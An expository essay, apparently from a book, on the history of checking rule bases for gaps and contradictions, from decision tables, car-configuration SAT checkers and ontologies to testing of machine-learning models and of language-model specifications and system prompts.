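Programmers were using decision tables in the 1960s, and they knew that a table could have missing or overlapping rules before anyone wrote a checker for expert systems. Jan Vanthienen of the University of Leuven brought the two subjects together. His group's tool, PROLOGA, helps people build a table in which these faults cannot arise. For the bank's loan decisions, such a table has one column for each of the eight kinds of applicant. The bank enters one decision in each column, so no applicant can be both approved and refused. The four columns for low-income applicants stay visibly empty until somebody fills them in. PROLOGA can then merge two columns that have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, such as employment.

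In Oslo in 1999, Vanthienen applied this approach to SEAR, an expert system that advised on human resources under Spanish social security law. Coenen reports that Vanthienen reorganized the system's rules into a hierarchy of decision tables. Each table could be checked separately, and each piece of knowledge appeared only once, so a maintainer could not update one copy and forget another.

Silvie Spreeuwenberg and Rik Gerrits of the Dutch company LibRT presented a different kind of tool at the same meeting. It used "meta-rules", which are rules about other rules, to search for faults in rules written for Aion, a commercial package. Aion's own inference engine ran the meta-rules, so the checker and the finished program could not interpret a rule differently. The tool was still an early test version, but it worked inside a package that developers were already using.

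In 2015 the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, published Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard way to write business decisions as tables. Vanthienen helped draft it. It is unclear whether LibRT's tool influenced the standard.

In DMN, each decision table must have a "hit policy", which specifies what should happen when several rules match the same case. A checker can then distinguish mistaken overlaps from intended ones.

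| Hit policy | If several rules match | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | This must not happen | Any overlap |
| Any | They must all give the same outcome | An overlap with different outcomes |
| Priority or first | The highest-ranked rule decides | A rule that never decides, because a higher-ranked rule covers all its cases |

If Bell Canada's overlapping rules about warning lamps had been written as a DMN table, the developers would have had to choose the policy "first", and a later maintainer would have known from this not to reorder the rows.

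### Rules as rectangles

PROLOGA inconveniently requires its users to divide every numerical input into ranges before they build the table. Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, found a way to check tables in which each rule has its own numerical limits. If a table has two inputs, such as income and loan size, they treat each rule as a rectangle on a graph, with one side for the range of incomes it covers and the other for the range of loan sizes. Two rules overlap if their rectangles do, and any area outside all the rectangles is a gap.

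For example, a bank might use three rules to decide applications for loans of up to $50,000 from people with incomes of up to $100,000. Each range below includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

- A: income 0–40,000 and loan 0–10,000 gives approve.
- B: income 30,000–100,000 and loan 5,000–30,000 gives refer to a loan officer.
- C: income 60,000–100,000 and loan 30,000–50,000 gives refuse.

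To find overlaps, the program moves a vertical line across the graph from the lowest income to the highest, keeping a list of the rules whose rectangles the line is crossing. Whenever the line reaches the end of a rectangle, the program compares the loan ranges of the rules on the list. At $40,000, where A ends, the list contains A and B. Their loan ranges both include $5,000–10,000, so the program reports an overlap for loans in that range to people who earn $30,000–40,000. At $100,000, the list contains B and C, but B's loan range stops where C's begins, so the program reports no overlap.

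The program finds gaps by dividing the graph into vertical strips wherever a rectangle begins or ends, then looking in each strip for loans that no rule covers.

| Income | Rules in the strip | Loans covered | Loans missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30,000 | A | 0–10,000 | 10,000–50,000 |
| 30,000–40,000 | A, B | 0–30,000 | 30,000–50,000 |
| 40,000–60,000 | B | 5,000–30,000 | 0–5,000 and 30,000–50,000 |
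| 60,000–100,000 | B, C | 5,000–50,000 | 0–5,000 |

The program then merges neighboring gaps that have the same loan range, which reduces the number of gaps from five to three. In one of these, the bank's rules miss people who earn at least $40,000 and want to borrow less than $5,000, who are probably its safest customers. If the table has more than two inputs, the program repeats the procedure for each additional column.

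Calvanese and colleagues measured the method's speed on large tables built from records of 235,629 loans from the lending website LendingClub. They trained decision trees to predict each loan's credit grade and turned every path through a tree into a rule, which gave nine tables without gaps or overlaps. They then introduced faults by widening or narrowing one condition in 10% of the rules. The times below are in seconds, on one core of an ordinary processor.

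| Rules (approx.) | 3 inputs: overlaps | 3 inputs: gaps | 5 inputs: overlaps | 5 inputs: gaps | 7 inputs: overlaps | 7 inputs: gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 1,500 | 24.5 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 30.7 | 18.3 |

The slowest search took half a minute. These times are not comparable with the hours COVER took on Bell Canada's rules, because a single table contains no chains of rules to follow.

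The number of reports matters as much as the speed, since somebody has to read them. On the largest table with seven inputs, the program reported 371 sets of overlapping rules and 518 gaps. Calvanese and colleagues wrote another program to imitate the output of a commercial editor, Signavio, and it produced 62,217 overlap reports and 43,552 gap reports for the same table. If three rules overlap in one place, the imitation also reports each of the three pairs, sometimes more than once. Signavio had not disclosed its method, so the comparison depends on how well the imitation reproduced its behavior.

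Calvanese and colleagues refer to the V&V specialists' work, discussing PROLOGA and citing a 1998 article by Vanthienen, Mues and Aerts whose title describes it as an illustration of "verification and validation" in building knowledge-based systems. Like ONCOCIN's checker, their program examines one table at a time, so it cannot establish whether the rules in another table make an overlap impossible. Calvanese and colleagues left linked tables for later work.

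### Options that no car can have

A car maker's rules are harder to check because they do form chains. In the early 2000s, Mercedes offered more than 1,000 options on its C-class, and on average the company built over 30,000 cars before it received the same order twice. DaimlerChrysler, its owner at the time, kept the rules for these options in a system called Dialog. Sinz (2002), in *Formal Verification in an Industrial Context*, gives examples of the three kinds of rule it contained:

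- A condition on an option: a police car must have a high-capacity battery and no model badge on the trunk.
- An automatic addition: a car for Belgium or Guatemala gets the equipment for a fire extinguisher.
- A choice of parts: an armored car needs a special seal on the driver's door.

A wrong rule could cost money in two ways. If Dialog rejected a car that the factory could have built, the company lost a sale. If it accepted one that the factory could not build, the assembly line might have to stop.

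Sinz, Kaiser and Küchlin, in *Formal methods for the validation of automotive product configuration data* (2003), describe BIS, a checker that they built for these rules at the University of Tübingen. BIS treats each option x as a statement that is true if the order includes x. C(x) is the condition that an order with x has to meet, and S(x) is the condition under which Dialog adds x automatically. The formula V describes every valid order:

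V = for every option x: (if S(x), then x) and (if x, then C(x)).

An option x can never appear in a car if no combination of options makes both V and x true. With 1,000 options there are 2^1000 combinations, or about 10^301, so BIS cannot try them all. It uses a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds a combination that makes a formula true or proves that none exists.

A small example has three rules. A heated windshield requires the large battery and the winter package. The large battery excludes a spare wheel, because both go in the same place. Dialog adds a spare wheel to every order with the winter package. To find out whether anyone can buy a heated windshield, the solver assumes that an order includes one and works out the consequences:

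1. The order must include the large battery and the winter package.
2. The winter package adds a spare wheel.
3. The large battery excludes the spare wheel, which is a contradiction.

Therefore, no customer can have a heated windshield, even though no two of the three rules conflict. When a rule allows a choice, such as "this engine or that one", the solver tries one option and, if it fails, goes back and tries the other.

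BIS uses the same test to find superfluous parts, which no valid order can need, and compulsory options, which every valid order must include. Neither check requires a written specification of the car, because a company obviously does not want to store a part that no car uses or offer an option that nobody can order. Even expert-system developers who wrote no requirements could have used such tests.

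The solver also helps when the rules change. Suppose a car needs a certain bracket if it has a roof box and a long body, and a roof box requires roof rails. If the company stops selling roof rails, no future car needs the bracket, even though the rule for the bracket does not mention rails. BIS finds such parts by comparing all the parts that valid orders can require just before the change with those they can require just after it.

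### What the checker found

For a C-class sedan, BIS examined 694 conditions on options and 127 automatic additions. Other rule sets were larger, with up to about 10,000 rules and 1,500 variables according to Sinz. Most proofs took less than a second, which he suggested was because the conflicting sets of rules were always small. These small sets resemble the short chains that Preece and Shinghal had found in expert systems.

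Knowing that an option is impossible doesn't help much when any of a thousand rules could be responsible, so BIS looked for a minimal set of rules that together caused the contradiction. In the example, all three rules belong to this set, since deleting any one of them would make the heated windshield possible. In one test on Mercedes data, the program reduced 1,017 rules to the 12 that caused a contradiction, and in another it reduced 1,139 rules to two. It could also print the reasoning step by step, and in the tests it never had to distinguish more than five cases.

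Sinz and colleagues report that BIS found real errors, some of which would have been expensive. They considered many of the errors obscure, as expected in rules that had already passed the company's other checks. One option that was impossible under the rules was also impossible in the car itself, because the designers had overlooked something. Sinz and colleagues do not say how many errors BIS found, so nobody can compare it with COVER or estimate how much it saved.

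False alarms were again a problem. Some contradictions did no harm because another part of Dialog or a later stage of production dealt with them, and several times the team had to add facts to its model to stop such reports. The model was also uncertain, because Dialog was a COBOL program without a precise description and specialists at the company had to explain its behavior to the researchers in long conversations. BIS could prove things only about this model. The staff could confirm a reported error by running the suspect order through the real system, but they could not check a successful proof this way. The team therefore regarded BIS as a debugging tool and did not claim that it proved the rules correct.

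Later work gave companies a way to judge which errors mattered. In *Model Counting in Product Configuration*, Kübler, Zengler and Küchlin used Mercedes data to count valid configurations, so that a company could see what share of them an error affected. This share is only a rough guide to the error's cost, because customers order some configurations far more often than others.

The Tübingen group also checked systems outside the car industry. Sinz and Küchlin checked the online help for Siemens medical scanners, where a particular machine might have two help packages for the same subject or none. For IBM, the group checked whether an expert system that started, stopped and repaired large sets of computer applications could repeat the same actions forever. The part they checked had 41 rules and 74 variables. Faults in the order of events had also troubled XCON's maintainers.

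These researchers knew something of the earlier work on expert systems. Sinz and colleagues cite XCON, describe Dialog's rules as a kind of expert system, and relate their results to a 1992 paper on the validation of such systems. But they present this connection as an insight about a system they had already built, and their solver came from automated theorem proving. There was also some contact at meetings. PSA Peugeot Citroën's Florence Sellini spoke in Oslo about checking product models in mechanical design, and the Tübingen group presented BIS in 2001 at the Florida AI conference, which had included several V&V papers two years earlier. The evidence suggests that the work was similar and that the researchers knew some of the older literature, but it does not show that they took their method directly from it.

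### Ontologies and classes without members

Ontologies were a recurring theme in Oslo. In the opening talk, Trevor Bench-Capon proposed using an ontology to validate an expert system and introduced PRONTO, a tool for doing so. Asked whether this would work with ready-made ontologies, such as those in health care, he answered that any kind would do if everyone concerned accepted its definitions. An ontology could then serve as part of the specification that most expert systems lacked, but only if the ontology itself was sound.

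A program called a reasoner can check one aspect of this. The bank's original loan rules contain a contradiction that also appears if the bank writes them as an ontology:

1. A wealthy defaulter is an applicant with a high income and a past default.
2. Every applicant with a high income is a low risk.
3. Every low-risk applicant is an approved applicant.
4. Every wealthy defaulter is a refused applicant.
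5. Nobody is both an approved and a refused applicant.

The reasoner adds a hypothetical member to the class "wealthy defaulter" and derives what must be true of that person. The first two statements imply that the person has a high income and is a low risk. The third implies that the person is an approved applicant and the fourth implies that the person is a refused one, but the fifth rules out being both, so the class can have no members. The ontology as a whole is still consistent, because its statements can all be true if there are no wealthy defaulters, but it becomes contradictory when the bank enters a real one.

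To find the statements responsible, a program can remove them one at a time and test the class after each removal. It puts a statement back only if the class can have members without it. The remaining statements form a minimal set, which in this case contains all five. A large ontology may have several such sets for one class, and the developer has to correct at least one statement in each.

KB-Reducer's label for the same fault, {high income, past default}, identifies the applicants for whom the rules contradict each other. A loan officer could use it to find affected customers, while a maintainer repairing the rules could use the minimal set to find the statements that may need changing.

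The two methods also miss different things. KB-Reducer finds the dangerous combination of inputs by itself. A reasoner that tests only the classes people have defined would miss it if nobody had defined "wealthy defaulter". It also wouldn't report that low-income applicants get no decision, because ontology reasoners normally treat missing information as unknown, not as an error.

Stefan Schlobach and Ronald Cornet described how to find these minimal sets in 2003, while working on DICE, a medical terminology for intensive care. In 2007 they wrote a longer paper with Zhisheng Huang and Frank van Harmelen, who had worked on formal specification for expert systems in the 1990s. The techniques owe more to logic and automated diagnosis than to anomaly checkers, but Asunción Gómez-Pérez had acknowledged a connection with expert systems much earlier, in the title of a 1994 report on evaluating ontologies,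 *From Knowledge Based Systems to Knowledge Sharing Technology*. In later work she divided evaluation into verification and validation and looked for inconsistency, incompleteness and redundancy, which are close to the anomalies Preece and others had defined.

Protégé, a widely used free ontology editor from Stanford, grew out of Mark Musen's work in the 1980s on a program that helped doctors enter treatment plans into ONCOCIN. ONCOCIN was the expert-system project that produced the first known anomaly checker. Protégé's users can run a reasoner to find classes that can have no members, and then see which statements are responsible. These reasoners work on different principles from the ONCOCIN checker.

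### How widely companies use the checks

The evidence is best for German car makers. Zengler (2014), in *New Formal Methods for Automotive Configuration*, reports that BMW began using the Tübingen group's software in production in May 2014, and that Audi, Volkswagen and Daimler had prototypes. Walter (2018) describes solver-based checking of parts lists as established in the industry, for models that customers could configure in up to 10^80 ways. Both accounts come from the university where the method was developed. Steinbeis, a German technology-transfer organization, has published a similar account of the software, but its Tübingen center, which Küchlin runs, sells the work.

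Other manufacturers may have made less progress. *Datenbasierte Erstellung und Überprüfung von Modellen zur Produkt- und Prozesskonfiguration*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology study on creating and checking configuration models, suggests that industrial companies still do not make full use of configuration systems for parts lists and work plans. A company without such a system has no central set of rules for a solver to check.

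It is easier to show that tools for decision tables and ontologies offer the checks than that people run them. Signavio's editor reported gaps and overlaps by 2016, and the open-source rule engine Drools later added similar checks for DMN tables. But a bank may own such an editor and never read its reports, or keep its lending rules in a spreadsheet. Reliable figures on the checks' use in 2025 or 2026 would require a survey like NASA's, with questions about which checks developers run and what they do with the reports.

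### Why the checks survived here

In all three fields, people still write the rules and need to read them. A bank may have to explain to a customer or a regulator why it refused a loan, and a car maker does not need past orders to know that a battery and a spare wheel cannot occupy the same space. Because the knowledge consists of written statements that a program can compare, anomaly checkers can be applied to it, as they could not be to neural networks.

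But this cannot be the whole explanation, because expert systems also consisted of written rules and most of their developers never used a checker. Convenience seems to explain much of the difference. NASA's consultants asked busy flight controllers to write new documents and learn new techniques, whereas a DMN editor with a gap check needs only the table its user has already written.

BIS's early history supports this. Several departments at DaimlerChrysler evaluated it favorably, but the company did not immediately adopt it for routine use. BIS read its data from intermediate files, and the staff would have preferred to run the checks from their usual Dialog screens. One of its components needed a paid license, which discouraged departments from trying it. The researchers had also provided a general tool for asking any logical question about valid orders, but it required users to translate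 their problem into logic, and hardly anyone wanted it. People used the ready-made tests, which they could start with a mouse click and which described the results in terms of options and parts.

Having someone responsible for errors also mattered. Many expert systems in Gill's study fell out of use when their developers left. A car maker has permanent staff whose job is to keep the product rules correct, and a mistake soon reaches a salesperson or a factory. Sinz (2006) argued that companies should treat writing rules for parts lists as programming, with style guides, debugging and tests. Under this approach, a department has to maintain the rules as it does its other software.

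In *Detection of Inconsistencies in Complex Product Configuration Data Using Extended Propositional SAT-Checking*, Sinz, Kaiser and Küchlin (2001) write that staff ran the checks after changing the rules or at regular intervals, and that the experts responsible for the product data examined each report. These experts could correct a rule, ask for a change to the car, or decide that the contradiction was an intended exception and leave it alone.

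## Techniques for learned models: inherited, reinvented or new

A car maker's checker compares written rules. Because a neural network has none, people who test learned models examine the training data, the test cases and the answers instead. Several of their techniques resemble ones that expert-system specialists had already tried. Ideas may have passed from one group to the other, but both groups also borrowed from ordinary software engineering, and sometimes they had the same idea independently.

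### Checking the data and the test cases

Suppose one of the bank's branches starts recording incomes in thousands of dollars, so an applicant who earns $52,000 appears in the data as earning 52. The training program accepts the number and produces a worse model without any error message. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), by Eric Breck and colleagues at Google, describes a program for catching such mistakes. The program calculates statistics from a first batch of data and proposes a schema, which lists the type and permitted values of each input. An engineer corrects the schema, and the program then compares every later batch with it and reports any differences as anomalies. A lower limit on income would expose the branch's error. Hundreds of teams at Google used the program on several petabytes of data a day, which is clear evidence that it was practical but not of how many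 faults it found.

CHECK did something similar in 1987 when it looked for rules that used undeclared values. But databases are the likelier source, because they already enforced permitted values by then, and *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of 144 papers, cites a review of data cleaning from a database journal.

Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests run. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed an equivalent for neural networks. They count a neuron, one of the network's units, as covered if at least one test makes its output exceed a threshold t:

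neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in some test) / (all neurons).

The two-unit network used to illustrate Reluplex has a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − 2x). With t = 0, a test at x = 0.8 covers only a, and another at x = 0.2 covers b. These two tests give 100% coverage but prove nothing about the inputs in between. DeepXplore searches for inputs that raise coverage and make several networks with the same task disagree. When they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. On average, DeepXplore found one such input per second on a laptop.

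V&V specialists had counted rules in the same way, for example to judge SYCOJET's test cases. Valerie Barr developed coverage measures for rule bases in the 1990s, and in 2001 she and Judith Klavans published a paper on verifying and validating language-processing programs, which Batarseh and colleagues include in their survey. Rule coverage is more useful than neuron coverage because a tester can read a rule that never fired and see which case is missing, such as an applicant with a past default, while an inactive neuron rarely shows which case to write. According to *Machine Learning Testing*, researchers had not established whether tests with higher coverage reveal more faults. The title of one paper it cites warns that such criteria "could be misleading".

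Mutation testing can also plant faults in a learned model. The tester can mislabel some of the training data, alter the training program or change numbers in the finished network, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues did in *DeepMutation* (2018). Changing one number slightly is less clearly a fault than typing "off" for "on" in a rule base, because the altered network may be as good as the original, and retraining from a different random start changes all the numbers anyway.

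An accuracy score can also miss real faults. For *Manifesting Bugs in Machine Learning Code* (2018), Cheng, Cao and colleagues planted faults in programs that train classifiers. Between 8% and 40% of the altered programs produced results statistically indistinguishable from those of the originals.

Machine-learning researchers borrowed mutation testing from software engineering, as expert-system specialists had. Like Preece and the Houston workshop before them, they also wanted a shared collection of faulty programs. In 2019 *Machine Learning Testing* recommended a public collection of machine-learning programs with real bugs, modeled on a collection of faulty conventional programs.

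### Tests that need no correct answer

Testers often don't know the right answer for a new case. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by running the program on two related cases and checking how the outputs relate. If a bank's model approves an applicant, it should also approve the same applicant with a higher income. A refusal in the second run reveals a fault, even if the tester doesn't know whether the first decision was right.

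Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced metamorphic testing under that name in a 1998 report on software testing. In 2008, Christian Murphy and colleagues applied it to machine learning with six relations. One is that reordering the training examples should not change what certain algorithms learn. *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) reports that these relations exposed real bugs in three machine-learning tools. In a 2018 study, Dwarakanath and colleagues planted bugs in image classifiers and caught 71% of them with relations of this kind.

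ScriptGen had used the same principle on ONCOCIN in 1989, when it compared recommendations within groups of patient histories. This is the closest match between the two eras because the two methods share a way of finding faults as well as a purpose. But machine-learning researchers got the technique from software testing. If anyone reinvented ScriptGen's idea, it was Chen's group, which was working on programs in general and had little reason to read about a chemotherapy expert system.

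A metamorphic test's usefulness depends on its relation. If somebody swapped "approve" and "refuse" throughout the bank's model, a test that changed only the order of the applicants would still pass, just as an anomaly checker would find nothing. The income test would catch the swap because it includes a fact about lending. People have to devise such relations, and an inaccurate one causes false alarms.

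In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for testing language programs that combines metamorphic relations with ordinary test cases. The tester lists the abilities a program needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. The first type has a known answer: a program that judges reviews should not call "the food was not good" positive. The second changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city's name with another. The third makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding "I hated it" to a review. Templates turn each sentence into hundreds of cases. In a trial with 18 people, those who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

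SAIC's experiment with nuclear-industry systems had a similar design, and the people who had a tool also did better. CheckList itself is closer to the function-based tests of the 1990s and to Rushby's minimum requirements, because the tester writes down what the program must at least be able to do. Ribeiro and colleagues credit software engineering with the idea.

| Technique | Closest expert-system predecessor | Likely source of the later version | How well the two match |
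|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on training data | CHECK's search for undeclared values | Databases | Similar check, but on data instead of rules |
| Neuron coverage | Share of rules that fired | Code coverage | Weak, because a neuron has no readable meaning |
| Mutation testing | Faults planted in GIBUS and other systems | Software engineering | Close, but an altered network may not be faulty |
| Metamorphic testing | ScriptGen's groups of histories | Software engineering | Very close |
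| Behavioral test suites | Function-based tests and minimum requirements | Software engineering | Close |

### Which literature the surveys cite

None of the first 244 references in *Machine Learning Testing* has a title about checking expert systems. The age of that literature cannot be the reason, because the list includes a 1976 paper on analyzing programs and a 1981 paper on testing programs whose correct output nobody knows. The survey's authors also sent a draft to the people they cited and asked about omissions. The recipients probably included Tim Menzies and Laura Pullum, who had both written about V&V for AI. Either nobody suggested the expert-systems literature or the authors decided it did not belong.

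The survey found no research on analyzing the requirements of machine-learning systems. It counted 119 papers on models trained with labeled examples, which are the easiest to test because the correct answers are already supplied. It found only one paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*, used "validation" in its older sense of checking that the right product was built. They had to add other words to their search because machine-learning researchers use the term differently. Their search terms for AI did not include "expert system" or "knowledge-based system", so they missed much of the old literature. From 1,164 papers they selected 90 and sorted the methods into trials, simulations, tests of the model alone and expert opinion. NASA's respondents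 in 1990 would have recognized most of these. Few of the 90 papers described checks that continue after a system goes into use, such as monitors that detect failures.

Batarseh and colleagues are the exception because they list work on knowledge-based systems and deep learning in the same table. But the link between the two fields depended on one teacher, Gonzalez, and one student, Batarseh.

Inventors may have cited work that a survey left out, so these lists are better evidence about the field than about individual inventors. But if the old methods had been an acknowledged source of the new ones, at least a few of the old methods should have appeared among 244 references.

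### Conflicts in a published specification

Language models have given developers a reason to write rules again. Companies publish specifications of how their models should behave and use them in training. Developers also write system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Both are written in ordinary language, but they can contain contradictions just as rule bases did.

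*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats two instructions as conflicting if nobody could satisfy both, as with "Respond in English" and "Respond in French". Preece and Shinghal's constraints were much like this, but developers had to declare each one in advance, whereas a language model now judges whether a conflict is possible. The procedure excludes instructions too vague to have a clear opposite, which could rule out many of the broad principles in a company's specification.

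Broad principles usually conflict only in particular situations. "Assume best intentions" and "do not help anyone cause harm" conflict when somebody asks for information that both a researcher and a poisoner could use. Similarly, the bank's rules contradicted each other only for applicants with a high income and a past default. KB-Reducer could derive that combination from the rules. Nobody can compute such conflicts from principles written in prose, so Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for difficult situations by generating them in bulk.

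They began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". These form about 5.5 million pairs, of which they sampled 150,000. Three language models wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, along with versions in which the user clearly favored one of them. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the main analysis used about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.

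Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scoring guide for each request, and the team used the guide to rate every answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, taking the higher figure of the two values, and set the threshold at 1.5. For example, if six models score 2 and six score 5, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

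Models from four companies may disagree simply because their makers want different things, so that number is not a count of contradictions. Better evidence comes from testing five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. A majority vote of three language models decided whether each answer complied. If the specification is consistent and the five models give very different answers, at least one answer should be acceptable. When all five fail, the specification itself may be at fault.

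| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

OpenAI's five models all failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues read examples and found conflicts between principles, such as assuming good intentions and preventing harm. They also found gaps in the specification. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, some models only refused while others also suggested safer forms of protection, and the specification gave no reason to prefer either response.

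The search depends on disagreement, so it can miss a conflict that every model resolves the same way. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusal fits the specification's accuracy requirement but not its instruction to present any point of view on request. The team happened to find this case among those with low disagreement.

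The judges were also unreliable. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while OpenAI's o3 objected to 35.5%, and agreement among the judges was only 0.42 on a version of the kappa statistic for several judges. One dispute concerned a home-school science course that left out evolution at the parents' request. The course contained nothing false, so o3 accepted it, but Claude considered the omission itself inaccurate. Such disputes may well reveal ambiguous wording, as the team argues, but they also make the failure rates uncertain. Five models with similar training could also share a fault that has nothing to do with the specification. *Mind the Gap* (2026) nevertheless repeats the finding as a reason to use such tests in assessing AI risks. Without a list of distinct contradictions, OpenAI could not tell from the percentages how many sentences it needed to rewrite.

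### Contradictions in system prompts

A system prompt is short enough to check piece by piece. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) divided the 1,490-line prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into 56 blocks. Comparing every block with every other under five rules would take up to 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks. Most pairs concern unrelated subjects, and skipping those left 100 to 200. ONCOCIN's checker had also saved work by comparing only rules that set the same parameter.

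Mason found 21 problems in four categories, which correspond closely to problems that V&V specialists had dealt with.

| Mason's category | Number | Example | Expert-system counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the to-do tool, but never use it when saving code changes | Conflict |
| Overlap | 13 | Three slightly different versions of "read a file before editing it" | Redundancy |
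| Unclear priority | 2 | Work in parallel, but follow these steps in order | Dependence on rule order |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | One rule blocks the editing tools and another blocks the alternative | Gap |

Even circularity has a counterpart, since the assistant could start a second assistant with the same tools, including the tool for starting assistants. Other mechanisms, not described in the prompt, limited how far this could go.

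V&V specialists would have questioned the four contradictions. "Never use the to-do tool when saving changes" looks like an exception to a general rule, and XCON's engine would have handled it by choosing the rule with more conditions. Decision tables now specify how to handle such overlaps. A language model has no documented policy, so nobody can tell from the text alone which instruction it will follow. Mason examined only the text and did not test whether the contradictions caused errors.

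Mason was also the only person to label the blocks and the problems, and used the same 21 problems as both the correct answers and the results, so the method's error rate is unknown. In a second phase, Mason asked language models to read three companies' prompts and note anything interesting, which produced 152 findings. According to a correction from October 2026, nobody recorded whether each finding was right. At least one looks serious. Google's Gemini CLI let users save preferences, but the form it used to summarize long conversations had no field for them, so a summary would delete them. Each part worked correctly alone, so checking them separately would not have revealed the problem.

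*ConInstruct* (2025) tested whether models warn users about contradictory instructions. Many models could identify the conflicts when asked, but usually did not mention them while carrying out a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, mentioned them in 32% of responses when the instructions contained one or two conflicts and in 64% when they contained five or six. MYCIN's engine did not report contradictions, but its maintainers could trace which rules had fired.

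Developers seem to test prompts very little. In 2025 Hasan and colleagues examined the tests in 39 open-source frameworks for building AI agents and 439 applications, and found that only about 1% involved prompts (*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks and Agentic Applications*). *Prompting in the Wild*, by Tafreshipour and colleagues, examined 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 public projects and found that developers had mentioned only 21.9% of them in their notes on what they had changed. Companies may test their commercial prompts more thoroughly in private. The public projects resemble the expert systems in NASA's survey, half of which had no written requirements.

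### Translating a policy into logic

Some companies turn written policies back into formal rules. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in 2025, use a language model to translate a policy document into logic. Suppose a bank's policy forbids loans to anyone with a past default, and its chatbot tells a customer with a default that she qualifies. The tool translates the conversation into two statements, "past default" and "approve". A solver proves that they cannot both be true under the policy, and the tool flags the answer.

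A simple version of this check would fail on the bank's original six rules. For a customer with a high income and a past default, they imply both "approve" and "refuse", and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the solver could prove whatever the chatbot said. The tool therefore has to look for contradictions in the policy first. Amazon's documentation lists conflicting rules, unused variables and unused values among the faults the tool reports, and CHECK looked for much the same faults in 1987.

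Amazon claims an accuracy of up to 99%, but the solver works only from the language model's translation of the policy. If the model translates "may refuse" as "must refuse", every later proof is about the wrong policy. The Tübingen group had the same difficulty with its model of Mercedes's rules, although the company's specialists could explain what a rule meant. Both methods come mainly from automated theorem proving.

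The work on specifications and prompts does not cite the verification of rule bases. Zhang and colleagues compare their search with "query by committee", a machine-learning method from 1992 that looks for examples on which several models disagree, and cite work on interpreting laws. Mason's reference list has only 11 works, including classic papers on software design from 1968 and 1972. Among the techniques for learned models, this work is the best example of independent reinvention. Its categories of fault are nearly the same as those used for rule bases, and it also compares rules within the same subject, but both ideas could occur to anyone who reads a long list of instructions carefully.

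### What was new, and what would no longer work

No program in 1990 could read a page of ordinary English and find two principles that conflict, or invent 400,000 realistic requests to test them, so these methods had no workable predecessor. DeepXplore's search for inputs was also new, because it follows the slope of a network's output to find inputs on which networks disagree, and if-then rules have no slope to follow. Miller's tests at the limits of a rule checked for errors in similar places, but a person had to know where those limits were.

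Some old methods would fail on a model with billions of parameters. EVA tested a rule for redundancy by removing it and checking whether anything changed. Doing this for each parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model, at one second per test, would take more than 220 years. It would also reveal little, since removing any single parameter usually has no noticeable effect. Methods based on labels or rule tables could not be applied, because the model has no explicit rules.

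Regression tests still work, but they need more runs. Devanbu and colleagues warn that methods may fail if they assume a program always behaves the same way. An expert system normally gave the same answer to the same case, so a new failure after a change meant the change had broken something. Suppose a language model answers each of 100 trusted cases correctly 95% of the time. An average of five will fail in each run even if nobody has changed anything, and the chance that all 100 pass is about 0.6%. The tester has to run each case many times and compare the pass rates before and after the change.

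Nobody appears to have measured what it cost to redevelop old ideas. The only relevant figure is the $0.27 Mason paid for language models to read the three companies' prompts, which excludes Mason's own labor and one model covered by a subscription. This is evidence that such searches have become cheap, but not that knowing about CHECK or COVER earlier would have saved anyone money.
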